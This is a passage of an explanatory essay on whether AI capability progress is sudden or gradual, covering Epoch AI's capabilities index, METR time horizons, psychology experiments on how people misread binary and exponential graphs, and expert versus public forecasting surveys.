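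The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines existing benchmarks instead. Epoch AI needs at least four benchmark scores for each model, from a pool of over three dozen tests. It estimates an ability for each model, and links ability to the expected score on each benchmark by an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))

Each benchmark has its own difficulty and steepness. Two models that share few useful tests can still be compared through other models that share tests with both. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

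The S-shaped curve also explains why scores on single benchmarks can rise quickly while the index rises steadily. Epoch AI points out that on a steep curve, a small gain in ability raises the score a lot. Suppose scores on one benchmark climb from 10 to 90 percent over 15 index points, and on another over 45. At the recent pace of 14 index points a year, that climb would take about 13 months on the first benchmark and more than three years on the second. Someone who follows only the first would see much more sudden progress.

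### Testing for acceleration

Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis found a jump in level and a faster trend on three of four measures. The finding rests on a test that compared the predictions of eight curves. The slowest was a straight line, meaning a constant pace, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. Between them were a pair of lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one break, and four curves that steepen gradually.

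Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data and measured the error in its predictions of the next six months' scores. It then added one more data point, refitted the curve and repeated the process until the data ran out. It tested the curves on later scores because a flexible curve can closely fit almost any set of past scores, but predicts badly if it has only fitted the noise. Epoch AI also left out data points in turn to see whether the ranking of the curves changed, and prepared the data in four ways, for example by counting only record-setting models or only major releases. The main conclusions held each time.

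The pair of lines predicted best on the ECI, on METR's time horizon and on an index of mathematics tests. On the fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. But several steepening curves also did well on the first three measures. These curves are smooth, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence that it jumped when reasoning models arrived.

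AI Impacts' formula can give the approximate size of the leap, if there was one. In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, the best model of June 2024 scored 130. At the older pace of six points a year, the record would have reached about 131.4 by 12 September. OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, that day. It scored 136.6, which put it about ten months ahead of the older trend, though the uncertainty in its score means the lead could be anywhere from about three to thirteen months. OpenAI's o1, released in December, was more than a year and a half ahead of that trend. Both leads are far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and one would expect a change of rate to produce a growing lead like this.

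In an earlier estimate using scores up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had grown 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before. The pace rose from roughly 8 index points a year to a little over 15, according to Tech Jack Solutions. METR's time horizon showed a smaller acceleration of 40 percent, starting in October 2024.

April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning models came out. One explanation for the early date is how analysts find a changepoint, the moment when a series seems to shift from one pattern to another. If they fit a line that can bend but can't have gaps, it has to start climbing before a jump in scores to reach the higher scores after it.

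The scores also suggest that progress sped up before reasoning models arrived. In the year after GPT-4's release in March 2023, the record score rose by about a third of a point. Over the next twelve months, non-reasoning models alone raised it by 11 points. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points either way, but someone who followed every release could reasonably have thought in early 2024 that progress had stalled.

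The two kinds of model also differ in several ways. Within a few months, developers began to use more computing power while a model answers, trained models to write out their reasoning, and relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Any of these changes could have contributed to the faster pace.

A specialist could accept that AI progress has accelerated without seeing a discontinuity. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reported that AI's time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically, but without "any very large jumps". It had earlier seemed plausible that very fast progress would bring the time horizon to eight hours by then, but this had not happened.

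### What a point on the scale is worth

Capability has no unit like the kelvin, which is the same amount at any temperature, so nobody can say whether going from 130 to 140 on the ECI is as large an improvement as going from 150 to 160. Expressing a jump in years of past progress solves only part of this problem. The jump would equal the same number of years if Epoch AI multiplied every score by ten, but stretching the upper half of the scale would still turn a steady trend into an acceleration.

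METR's scale is easy to understand because it uses minutes and hours, but Nguyen and Fithian found that human time measures difficulty unevenly. For AI, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was four minutes, in the range where difficulty rises slowly, so its successors could multiply their time horizons with a modest gain in ability. This unevenness can't explain the fast growth at lengths of several hours, where difficulty rises more evenly with time.

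The rate of growth is more certain than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. If METR had misjudged all of these times by as much as people typically differ from one another, the time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the task times by the same number raises or lowers the trend without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to faster engineers, because it would then have underestimated the length of those tasks in particular.

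METR's revisions show how much the measured pace of recent progress depends on the test. METR reported that moving from the first version of its measure to version 1.1 hardly changed the doubling time since 2019 but cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The test was also beginning to run short of tasks that the strongest models couldn't do. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations that had inflated time horizons more for recent models than for older ones, and warned that results were becoming more sensitive to choices made in the analysis (METR 2026).

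The uncertainty is large enough to hide a sizeable jump. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, which is almost a year of progress even at the fastest pace METR has fitted.

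Indexes built from different tests can also give different results for the same model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 166 on the ECI, compared with 162 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That gain equals more than three months of progress at the recent pace. But *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that both models scored 61 on the company's main index. It did find a large gain in efficiency, with Astra using a third as many tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) as Sol on coding tasks.

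Even within Epoch AI's data, whether progress looks discontinuous depends on the subject tested. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A mathematician and a programmer who tried the model could reasonably have disagreed about whether AI had just advanced.

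Epoch AI also cautions that AI progress may not have sped up as much outside mathematics and programming. The three measures that show a speedup are concentrated in these subjects, where a computer can check answers automatically. This makes reinforcement learning easy to apply, and AI companies have deliberately targeted them. WeirdML is also a coding test, but recent training has not focused on its restrictive conditions.

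### Tasks from ordinary jobs

The largest attempt to measure progress on other kinds of work is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech. It examines whether AI takes over tasks abruptly, like a wave, or improves at many tasks at once, like a tide.

The researchers started from a US government database of job tasks and used GPT-4 to select those where a language model might save at least 10 percent of the time. The selected tasks were mostly text-based office work, such as writing a plan or answering a customer. From 6,648 of these tasks, the researchers produced about 12,000 specific examples and gave each to 5 of 41 language models. People with experience of the work then gave the results more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant a manager would accept the result without changes, and scores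 from 4 to 6 meant it was useful after editing.

We can test whether AI progress comes in waves by measuring how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer. If they fall steeply, a model completes nearly all tasks below a certain length and almost none above it. As models improve, that length increases, and workers see AI go from nearly always failing at their tasks to nearly always succeeding. If success rates fall gradually, better models succeed a little more often on tasks of every length.

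Mertens and colleagues found that 60 percent of responses scored at least 7 overall, and that making a task ten times as long reduced the chance of success by only about 7 percentage points. In METR's data the slope is four times as steep, so the same increase in length would reduce success from 60 percent to 34. Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every length. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60 percent to over 70.

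The same results look very different when expressed as a time horizon, the length of task that models can complete at a given success rate. The time horizon doubled every 2.7 months, about a 22-fold increase in a year, while the success rate rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. When success hardly depends on task length, a small rise in the success rate lets models complete much longer tasks at the given rate. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure speed by the success rate, because in that case the time horizon could double very quickly with almost no additional automation.

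Subject matter doesn't seem to explain the difference from METR's results. METR tests mostly software work, but the study's slope for computer and mathematical jobs was almost as gentle as its average. Dropping METR's shortest tasks hardly changed METR's slope either. Mertens and colleagues think a more likely reason is that METR's tasks are more deterministic, such as finding a particular bug, whereas much ordinary work has many acceptable answers. That fits the 20-step example, in which the sharp rise came from requiring every step to be right.

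Each task in the study had to fit into a single prompt and models had to answer in at most 700 words, so the study left out work in which an AI agent opens files, uses software or tries again after a failure. It also ended before the coding agents of late 2025 that changed Karpathy's mind. Even if AI suddenly became adequate at a different set of tasks each month, the average over thousands of tasks would still rise gradually, much as the share of successful models did in the random seed experiments. The results are good evidence against a sudden takeover of office work as a whole during those months, but some workers may still have experienced a jump.

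### The trend at the end of 2026

The top ECI score kept rising by close to 14 points a year until the summer of 2026. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that this was above the trend for reasoning models, but call it "just one data point". The top score in June was 162.5, and a rise of 14 points a year would have brought it to about 168 by early November. By that simple calculation, Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of trend.

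Revisions to the scores can be more than half that size. Epoch AI first gave GPT-6 Astra 166, almost exactly on the same line, but by November listed it at 169, nearly three months ahead of the line. AI Impacts would generally start a new trend after two surprises in a row, and Fable 5.2 was the second if the higher score is right, but there has been only one if the lower score is. The judgment that progress has sped up again may therefore depend on a difference of three points on a scale with no natural unit.

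METR also published new measurements in November. In their title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that the capabilities relevant to AI research are "improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

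Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tried six models on work from its own office. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. But this is another all-or-nothing measure, so a model could improve a great deal and still fall short.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks exaggerate both how capable AI is and how fast it is improving, because testers choose clear-cut tasks that a machine can grade. Naam converted ECI scores into estimated time horizons and compared them with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures for the research tasks their AI completes. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure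 also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend.

These large gaps are good reason not to read a time horizon as the length of job that an office can give to AI, but they are weaker evidence about the rate of progress. METR gives every model the same tasks, while researchers choose what to give an AI and may choose harder work as it improves. The success rate they see could then stay almost level even while the models were improving quickly.

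## Experiments on how people read trends

People can disagree about how sudden a change was because they saw the same data presented in different forms. Psychologists have measured this effect, mostly with graphs of climate and epidemic data.

### The lake that stopped freezing

Residents of Princeton, New Jersey, used to skate and play hockey on Lake Carnegie in winter. Grace Liu, then an undergraduate at Princeton University, talked to long-term residents, searched newspaper archives and found that skating there had declined sharply over the past century. The town had no dramatic floods or wildfires, but people felt the loss of the ice. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, an account by Liu's research team, says this made the team wonder whether yes-or-no facts, such as whether a lake froze, make gradual change easier to notice.

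*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in experiments with 799 people. Participants read about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on its lake. Some then saw a graph of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, while others saw whether the lake had frozen each winter over the same period. The researchers generated the data so that the two trends were equally strong. Participants then rated the impact of climate change on the town from 1 to 10.

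People who saw the lake record gave an average rating of 7.5, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures, according to SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. When the researchers used real records from five lakes, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7. People who saw the lake record also thought the temperature had changed more, although their graph showed no temperatures.

Liu and colleagues report the effect on perceived impact as a Cohen's d of 0.40, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.54. This statistic compares the gap between two groups with the variation inside them:

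Cohen's d = difference between the group averages ÷ typical spread of ratings within a group

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.40 means that, about 61 percent of the time, a randomly chosen person who saw the lake record would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who saw temperatures. The format clearly affected the ratings, but the two groups still overlapped a great deal.

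In a follow-up, the researchers asked 398 people whether they noticed a changepoint and which year had the biggest shift. SciCommBites reports that 73 percent of people shown the lake record noticed a changepoint, compared with 56 percent of those shown temperatures. The lake group also agreed more closely on the year. Liu and colleagues call the sudden shift an illusion because the underlying trend was gradual. But more than half of the temperature group also saw a shift, so people seem quick to find breaks in gradual data whatever the format.

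Steady warming can produce a record that seems to change abruptly. Suppose a town's average winter temperature rises steadily from −1.5 to +1.5 degrees over 75 years, single winters typically differ from the average by about one degree, and the lake freezes in any winter below zero. The chance of ice falls from 93 to 69 percent in the first 25 years, from 69 to 31 percent in the next 25, and from 31 to 7 percent in the last 25. The record of whether the lake froze therefore changes fastest in the middle period, even though the average temperature rises by one degree in each period. Luck also produces runs of frozen or ice-free winters, and people can easily mistake the end of a long run for a turning point.

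The illusion may not be the whole explanation. *Informing the Boiling Frog* mentions that people may feel an emotional connection to a frozen lake or find a yes-or-no graph easier to read. In both groups, participants who saw a changepoint rated the impact of climate change higher, but this doesn't prove that seeing the changepoint raised their ratings, because people who already think the climate has changed a lot may be more likely to see one.

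### Applying the result to AI

Liu and colleagues did not test AI, so applying their results to it is an inference. A score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index varies by degree, like the temperature record, while whether a system can do a certain job is a yes-or-no question, like the record of ice. A specialist may follow the score, while an office manager may try an AI model now and then and remember only whether it worked. If people read AI progress as they read the climate graphs, the manager is more likely to see a sudden shift and may also think the total change was larger. This effect could add to the jumps that all-or-nothing scoring produces in the scores themselves.

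The comparison works best for jobs that AI does unreliably. A model may get a spreadsheet right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, while its success rate climbs over a year. A manager may later remember a single month as when AI "started working". The comparison works less well if a model goes from never managing a job to always managing it, because the switch is then real.

Participants in the experiments also saw 80 years of data at once, whereas people who try AI see one result at a time. If they record only whether the system succeeded or failed, a long run of failures gives no sign that it is improving. They could therefore miss years of progress and then overestimate it when the system starts to succeed, though the experiments only tested how people read a complete record.

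The participants' agreement about dates is a reason for caution when many users name the same month as a turning point. The users may agree because yes-or-no results make a steady rise in capability look like a break. But the participants who agreed had all seen the same kind of graph, while real users try AI on different jobs, which should go from failure to success at different times. If translators and accountants both name the same month, a new model or product is a better explanation than an illusion.

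Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, thinks that grouping data can have a similar effect. In *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home*, Dubey describes a graphic from The Economist that shows Arctic sea ice in only 1980, 2000 and 2019. Readers see steps where a full graph would show a slope. The lake experiments did not test graphics like this one. If Dubey is right, though, numbered generations of AI models may also encourage people to see steps, because someone who tried only GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 missed the models released in between.

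### Underestimating growth that multiplies

Some measures of AI, such as METR's time horizon, grow exponentially, which means they multiply by a constant factor over equal periods of time. People tend to underestimate this kind of growth even when they see every data point, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) reports that researchers have documented the bias in many contexts and populations, using both experiments and observational data.

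*Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) asked 521 people to continue the trend in a scatterplot. The researchers varied whether the trend was linear or exponential, whether the vertical axis was linear or logarithmic, how much the points scattered around the trend, and whether people answered by pointing or by giving a number. People continued linear trends precisely and with little bias, but they consistently underestimated exponential trends when the points were scattered, whichever way they answered. The error was smaller when the points were not scattered.

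Much of this research goes back to a 1975 experiment by the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria, who asked people to continue exponentially growing series by intuition. They described the answers with a model in which people do expect exponential growth, but at far too low a rate:

true value = e^(b × time)

typical guess = α × e^(β × b × time)

Here b sets the true rate of growth, and β is the proportion of that rate that people take into account. Wagenaar and Timmers' *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978) summarizes the earlier results, in which α was 1 or slightly above and β was typically below 0.2. If a quantity doubles every year, someone with an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 expects it to grow by about 15 percent a year. They expect it to double in five years, but it actually grows 32-fold.

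The psychologist Gregory Jones disputed this model in *Perception of inflation* (1984). Jones reanalysed a study by Gideon Keren that had used Wagenaar's theory and methods, and argued that a polynomial, such as a quadratic curve (one based on the square of time), fitted people's answers better than a weakened exponential. Jones agreed that people misperceive exponential growth but disagreed about what they imagine instead. Ciccione and colleagues later reached a similar view. They could explain their own data by supposing that people sometimes mistake a noisy exponential graph for a quadratic curve.

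A person with a weakened exponential in mind expects a constant percentage growth rate that is too low, while a person with a quadratic in mind expects the percentage growth rate to keep falling. A quadratic forecast can be nearly right for the next year and much too low later. Suppose a quantity has gone from 1 to 2 to 4 in successive years. The quadratic curve through those points gives 7 for the next year, close to the true 8, but it gives 16 instead of 32 three years ahead and 29 instead of 128 five years ahead.

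Wagenaar and Timmers found that extra data points did not improve people's extrapolations. Someone who checks on AI progress every month may therefore see far more data points than someone who checks every two years and still not learn the shape of the curve.

### Growth rates and doubling times

The wording of a growth figure can change how badly people misjudge it. In March 2020, when the news was full of warnings about exponential growth, Schonger and Sele (2021, *Intuition and exponential growth*) described an imaginary epidemic to 227 students at Swiss universities. They excluded students of mathematics, science and engineering, and the largest groups studied law, medicine and architecture. The students had to estimate, without a calculator, how many cases a country with 974 would have after 30 days. One group got a daily growth rate and the other the equivalent doubling time.

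| Growth as described to students | True number after 30 days | Median guess | Share who guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% |
| doubles every 8 days | about 13,000 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26% a day | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| doubles every 3 days | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |

In the faster epidemic, cases double ten times in 30 days. The median guess was equivalent to about eight doublings among students given the doubling time, and about four among those given the growth rate. Straight-line growth of 26 percent of the original number each day would give roughly 8,600 cases, so the second group's median was much closer to the straight-line result than to the correct answer.

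At the end of the study, 83 percent of the students in the growth-rate group and 91 percent of those in the doubling-time group correctly thought that most other participants had guessed too low. Most of the students who thought this had also guessed too low themselves.

METR already reports the growth of AI's time horizon as a doubling time, which these results suggest is easier to understand. Readers given an annual growth rate instead might expect much less growth.

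Students did even worse when the growth rate changed. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked students how many cases the country would avoid if it slowed the epidemic from the faster rate to the slower one. The right answer is about 985,000, almost all of them. Schonger and Sele then compared each student's answer with the difference between their guesses for the two epidemics. Among students who were asked about slowing the epidemic first, 66 percent of the growth-rate group and 76 percent of the doubling-time group gave an answer smaller than their own guesses implied.

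Much of the dispute about AI concerns such changes of rate. METR estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Over two years, the slower rate produces about 13-fold growth and the faster one almost 300-fold. The students judged a slowdown in an epidemic, but if people misjudge an acceleration in a similar way, a reader could know both doubling times and still not see how much the resulting growth differs.

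People also underestimate exponential growth that has already happened. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent on average. If people remember AI in the same way, they may think older models were better than they were and so underestimate the total improvement.

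Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made considerably smaller errors in extrapolating growth when they saw an inverse measure, which falls as the process grows. Crowding, for example, can be measured as residents per square kilometre, which rises, or as land per resident, which falls. Even so, only about a quarter of the people shown falling numbers extrapolated them correctly. For AI, the falling cost of a fixed task might be easier to extrapolate than the rising amount of work a dollar buys.

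### Linear and logarithmic graphs

Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and people extend straight lines well. Logarithmic graphs help people predict exponential growth, but they also cause other mistakes.

Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers graphs of the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. Some graphs had linear axes and others logarithmic ones. The axis for cases ended at either 1,000, which suited the data, or 10,000, as it might if the graph also had to fit a country with a more advanced outbreak. For the three fastest epidemics, people underestimated most on linear axes that ended at 10,000. On logarithmic axes, the range made no significant difference. For those fast epidemics, logarithmic graphs were generally no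 better than linear graphs whose range suited the data.

Graphs of AI progress have the same problem, because a linear axis has to stretch to fit the newest model. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours, which is 180 times as long. If Opus 4.6 is plotted 18 centimetres high on a linear graph, GPT-4 is one millimetre high. The curve looks flat for years and then rises steeply near the right-hand edge, and readers may mistake the bend for a changepoint. If exponential growth continues, a graph drawn a year later to fit the newest model will show the bend a year further to the right.

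In *Is my visualization better than yours*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) suspected that earlier experiments on the two kinds of axis had produced conflicting results because some tested reading and others tested prediction. They showed Lithuanian university students the same invented case numbers for three countries on one kind of axis or the other, and analysed 95 students' answers.

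| Question | Correct with linear axis | Correct with logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| In which of two periods did Spain's daily cases rise more? | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between two countries change? | 93% | 54% |
| Which of two countries will a third one resemble? | 60% | 96% |

In the first question, the point for day 6 lay about halfway between the lines for 100 and 1,000 cases. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal multiples, so the halfway point is √(100 × 1,000), or about 316, and the right choice was 300. Many students chose 500, as if the axis were linear. In the second question, 52 percent of those with logarithmic graphs misread the axis as linear and thought the two rises were equal. Students predicting the number of cases on day 10 guessed too low from linear graphs and too high from logarithmic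 ones.

A logarithmic graph of AI progress may therefore help the public see where the trend is heading but hide how much larger each step is than the last. Someone who reads the axis as linear sees the same amount added each year, and may wonder why specialists find the straight line remarkable.

Scientists can struggle with logarithmic graphs too. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite an experiment in which professional ecologists interpreted graphs more accurately when the axes were linear. They also cite one in which logarithmic axes made both reading and prediction worse, so the difference between the two tasks may not always hold.

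### What mathematical training changes

Studies differ on whether mathematical knowledge reduces exponential growth bias. Ciccione and colleagues found that people who knew more mathematics underestimated exponential trends less. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues report that neither mathematical sophistication nor experience with growth processes made a difference in the 1975 experiment. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a systematic review, notes that researchers have found the bias even in people with an advanced mathematical education.

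Melnik-Leroy and colleagues compared 48 computer science students with 47 students of foreign languages, who had taken no mathematics at university. At first they found no significant difference between the groups on any question, although 62 percent of the computer science students misread the halfway point on the logarithmic axis, compared with 31 percent of the language students. Only about 24 students from each subject saw each kind of graph, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

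The researchers then gave everyone a short lesson on reading the graphs. Both groups made fewer mistakes afterwards, and the students with more mathematical training improved more. Perhaps their training gave them knowledge that they didn't use until somebody pointed out the problem.

Lammers and colleagues also reduced the bias by having participants work through extra arithmetical steps before giving a final estimate, according to *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*. People who received this help also supported social distancing more. But simple explanations don't always work, and Melnik-Leroy and colleagues list several failed attempts that used tables or graphs.

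People don't know where their errors in growth problems come from. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) offered people help with the arithmetic in such problems and measured how much they would pay for it. The amount was barely related to how much the help would have improved their answers.

Several of the experiments asked for intuitive guesses, and some of the bias would disappear if people had time and a calculator. Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, and anyone who works this out will correctly estimate the faster epidemic in Schonger and Sele's experiment. Specialists who forecast AI progress usually calculate, so they may make better forecasts than other people even if their intuition for exponential growth is no better.

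### Knowing the mathematics and knowing the field

A calculation helps only if it uses the right curve, and a forecaster can't identify that curve by mathematics alone. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, German experts and journalists warned that infections would rise exponentially without special measures. *COVID-19, mathematics education, and the evaluation of expert knowledge* examined the number of people who fell ill each day before Germany's lockdown. A straight line accounted for about 96 percent of the variation, and an exponential model for only about 42 percent. A forecaster who knew that people underestimate exponential growth and corrected for it here could have predicted far too many cases.

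AI forecasters face a similar choice, because for long stretches the same models' results have risen roughly linearly on the Epoch Capabilities Index and exponentially on METR's time horizon. A mathematician who knew nothing about either measure might reasonably expect exponential growth on both. An AI researcher would know that the two measures behave differently, and might also know on which tests the newest models already score near the maximum.

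The graph experiments provide little evidence about this second kind of knowledge. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues' two groups differed in mathematical training, but neither consisted of specialists in epidemics. To separate the two kinds of knowledge for AI, a study would need to give the same graphs to AI researchers and to equally numerate people who don't follow the field. If the AI researchers made better forecasts, mathematical skill could not be the reason.

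Exponential growth bias also can't explain every surprise. The forecaster whose 24-hour estimate for the end of 2026 proved too low had worked from the exponential trend, so the error didn't come from assuming linear growth. The bias better explains why some people are surprised when an exponential trend continues.

Even for those people, the experiments differ from ordinary life. They gave participants a clean series of numbers, told them what it measured and asked for an answer within minutes. Most people never see a graph of AI progress. They learn about it from a product they use, a news story or a colleague, and have to work out for themselves what is growing and how to measure it. Schonger and Sele also paid every student the same fee regardless of their answers, while a business that misjudges AI can lose money.

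The students also got no feedback on their guesses, whereas people who use AI find out repeatedly whether it did more than they expected. Someone who has underestimated several models in a row may learn to expect more, or may get used to being surprised. An experiment with a single short session can't show which is more common.

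## What surveys and forecasts show

The graph experiments tested how people continue a line a researcher has drawn, while surveys about AI ask what people expect from the real technology, given what they already know. No published survey seems to have asked both experts and the public directly whether AI progress has been sudden. But several have asked both groups when AI will reach particular milestones, and AI has now reached enough of them to compare the answers with what happened.

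### Expectations as a stand-in for surprise

Two surveys cover questions close to whether AI progress is discontinuous, but neither includes the public. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covers 2,778 AI researchers and includes questions about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. For METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast. The median estimates were 20.5 percent for experts and 18 percent for superforecasters, on the assumption that AI already outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. They would have learned little from a better-than-human score on day-long research tasks, because many already expected AI to reach the maximum score on that test by 2027.

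Both surveys cover a possible future acceleration, whereas specialists and the public disagree about progress they have already seen. Forecasts of particular milestones can partly fill this gap. If AI reaches a milestone in 2028, that is two years early for someone who expected it in 2030 and nine years early for someone who expected it in 2037. A group that expects slower progress is therefore more surprised when AI reaches the milestone.

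Surprise is an imperfect measure of discontinuity, because an advance can be early without being sudden. For example, AI could arrive nine years ahead of someone's forecast through hundreds of small improvements, and people who kept revising their forecasts would have many small surprises instead of a large one. Surprise also depends on awareness, since someone who never hears about a milestone isn't surprised by it.

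### Who is on the panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the best source for the comparison because the Forecasting Research Institute asks all three groups the same questions. In its first months the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry group worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so laboratory insiders were a small minority of the panel.

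The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public members had taken part in earlier studies and were especially engaged. The institute weights their answers to match the American population, but weighting can't correct for their unusual engagement, so the real gap between experts and the public may be wider than LEAP measures.

Many LEAP questions resolve against a published figure, such as a benchmark score or a yearly total for private investment in AI. Where no such figure exists, the panel decides by vote. One such question is whether more than half of the panelists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the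 cost of human labour. The median expert gives this an 80 percent chance and, if it happens, a median date of 2050.

The panel's best-known error also involved a vote. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute first reported that experts gave this scenario a 23 percent chance. In fact, 23 percent was the experts' forecast of the share of panelists who would choose it, in December 2030, as the closest match to reality.

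A predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who is sure that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote in a two-way race thinks the candidate is certain to win. Similarly, a panelist who is sure that 23 percent of colleagues will choose the rapid scenario may think it has no chance of winning a majority. And even if a majority did choose it as the closest match, some of what it describes might not have happened. Readers raised both problems in November 2025, and the institute corrected its report. This is the closest LEAP comes to asking whether AI will change the world abruptly, but we can't tell from the answers how likely the experts think that is.

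The gap between experts and the public is clearer on ordinary questions. In the first three survey waves of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71 percent of comparisons and more in 21 percent. Experts expected driverless cars to provide 20 percent of American rideshare trips by the end of 2030, up from a fraction of one percent, while the public expected 12 percent. Experts also disagree with one another. The paper attributes about half of the total variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

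### Agreement about 2026, disagreement about later years

In the April and May 2026 wave, respondents answered questions about METR's time horizon, in the stricter version that requires 80 percent success. They also answered a question repeated from summer 2025 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040, using the Technological Richter Scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. On this scale, level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as the credit card, level 8 is a technology of the century such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The table gives results from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

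| Group | Median time horizon expected at end of 2026 | Median date for eight-hour tasks | Average expected impact, summer 2025 | Average expected impact, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and all three groups expected it to roughly double, to about three hours, by December. Their forecasts for later years differ much more. The public's median date for reaching eight hours implies that the increase from three hours, about 1.4 doublings, will take about 11 years.

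Exponential growth bias can't be the whole reason. If the record rose each year by as much as the public expected it to rise in 2026, it would reach eight hours in 2029. The public's median date is eight years later than this straight-line forecast, and the experts' date is also later than a straight-line forecast based on their own expectations. Many respondents may have expected AI to run into an obstacle, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing their answers.

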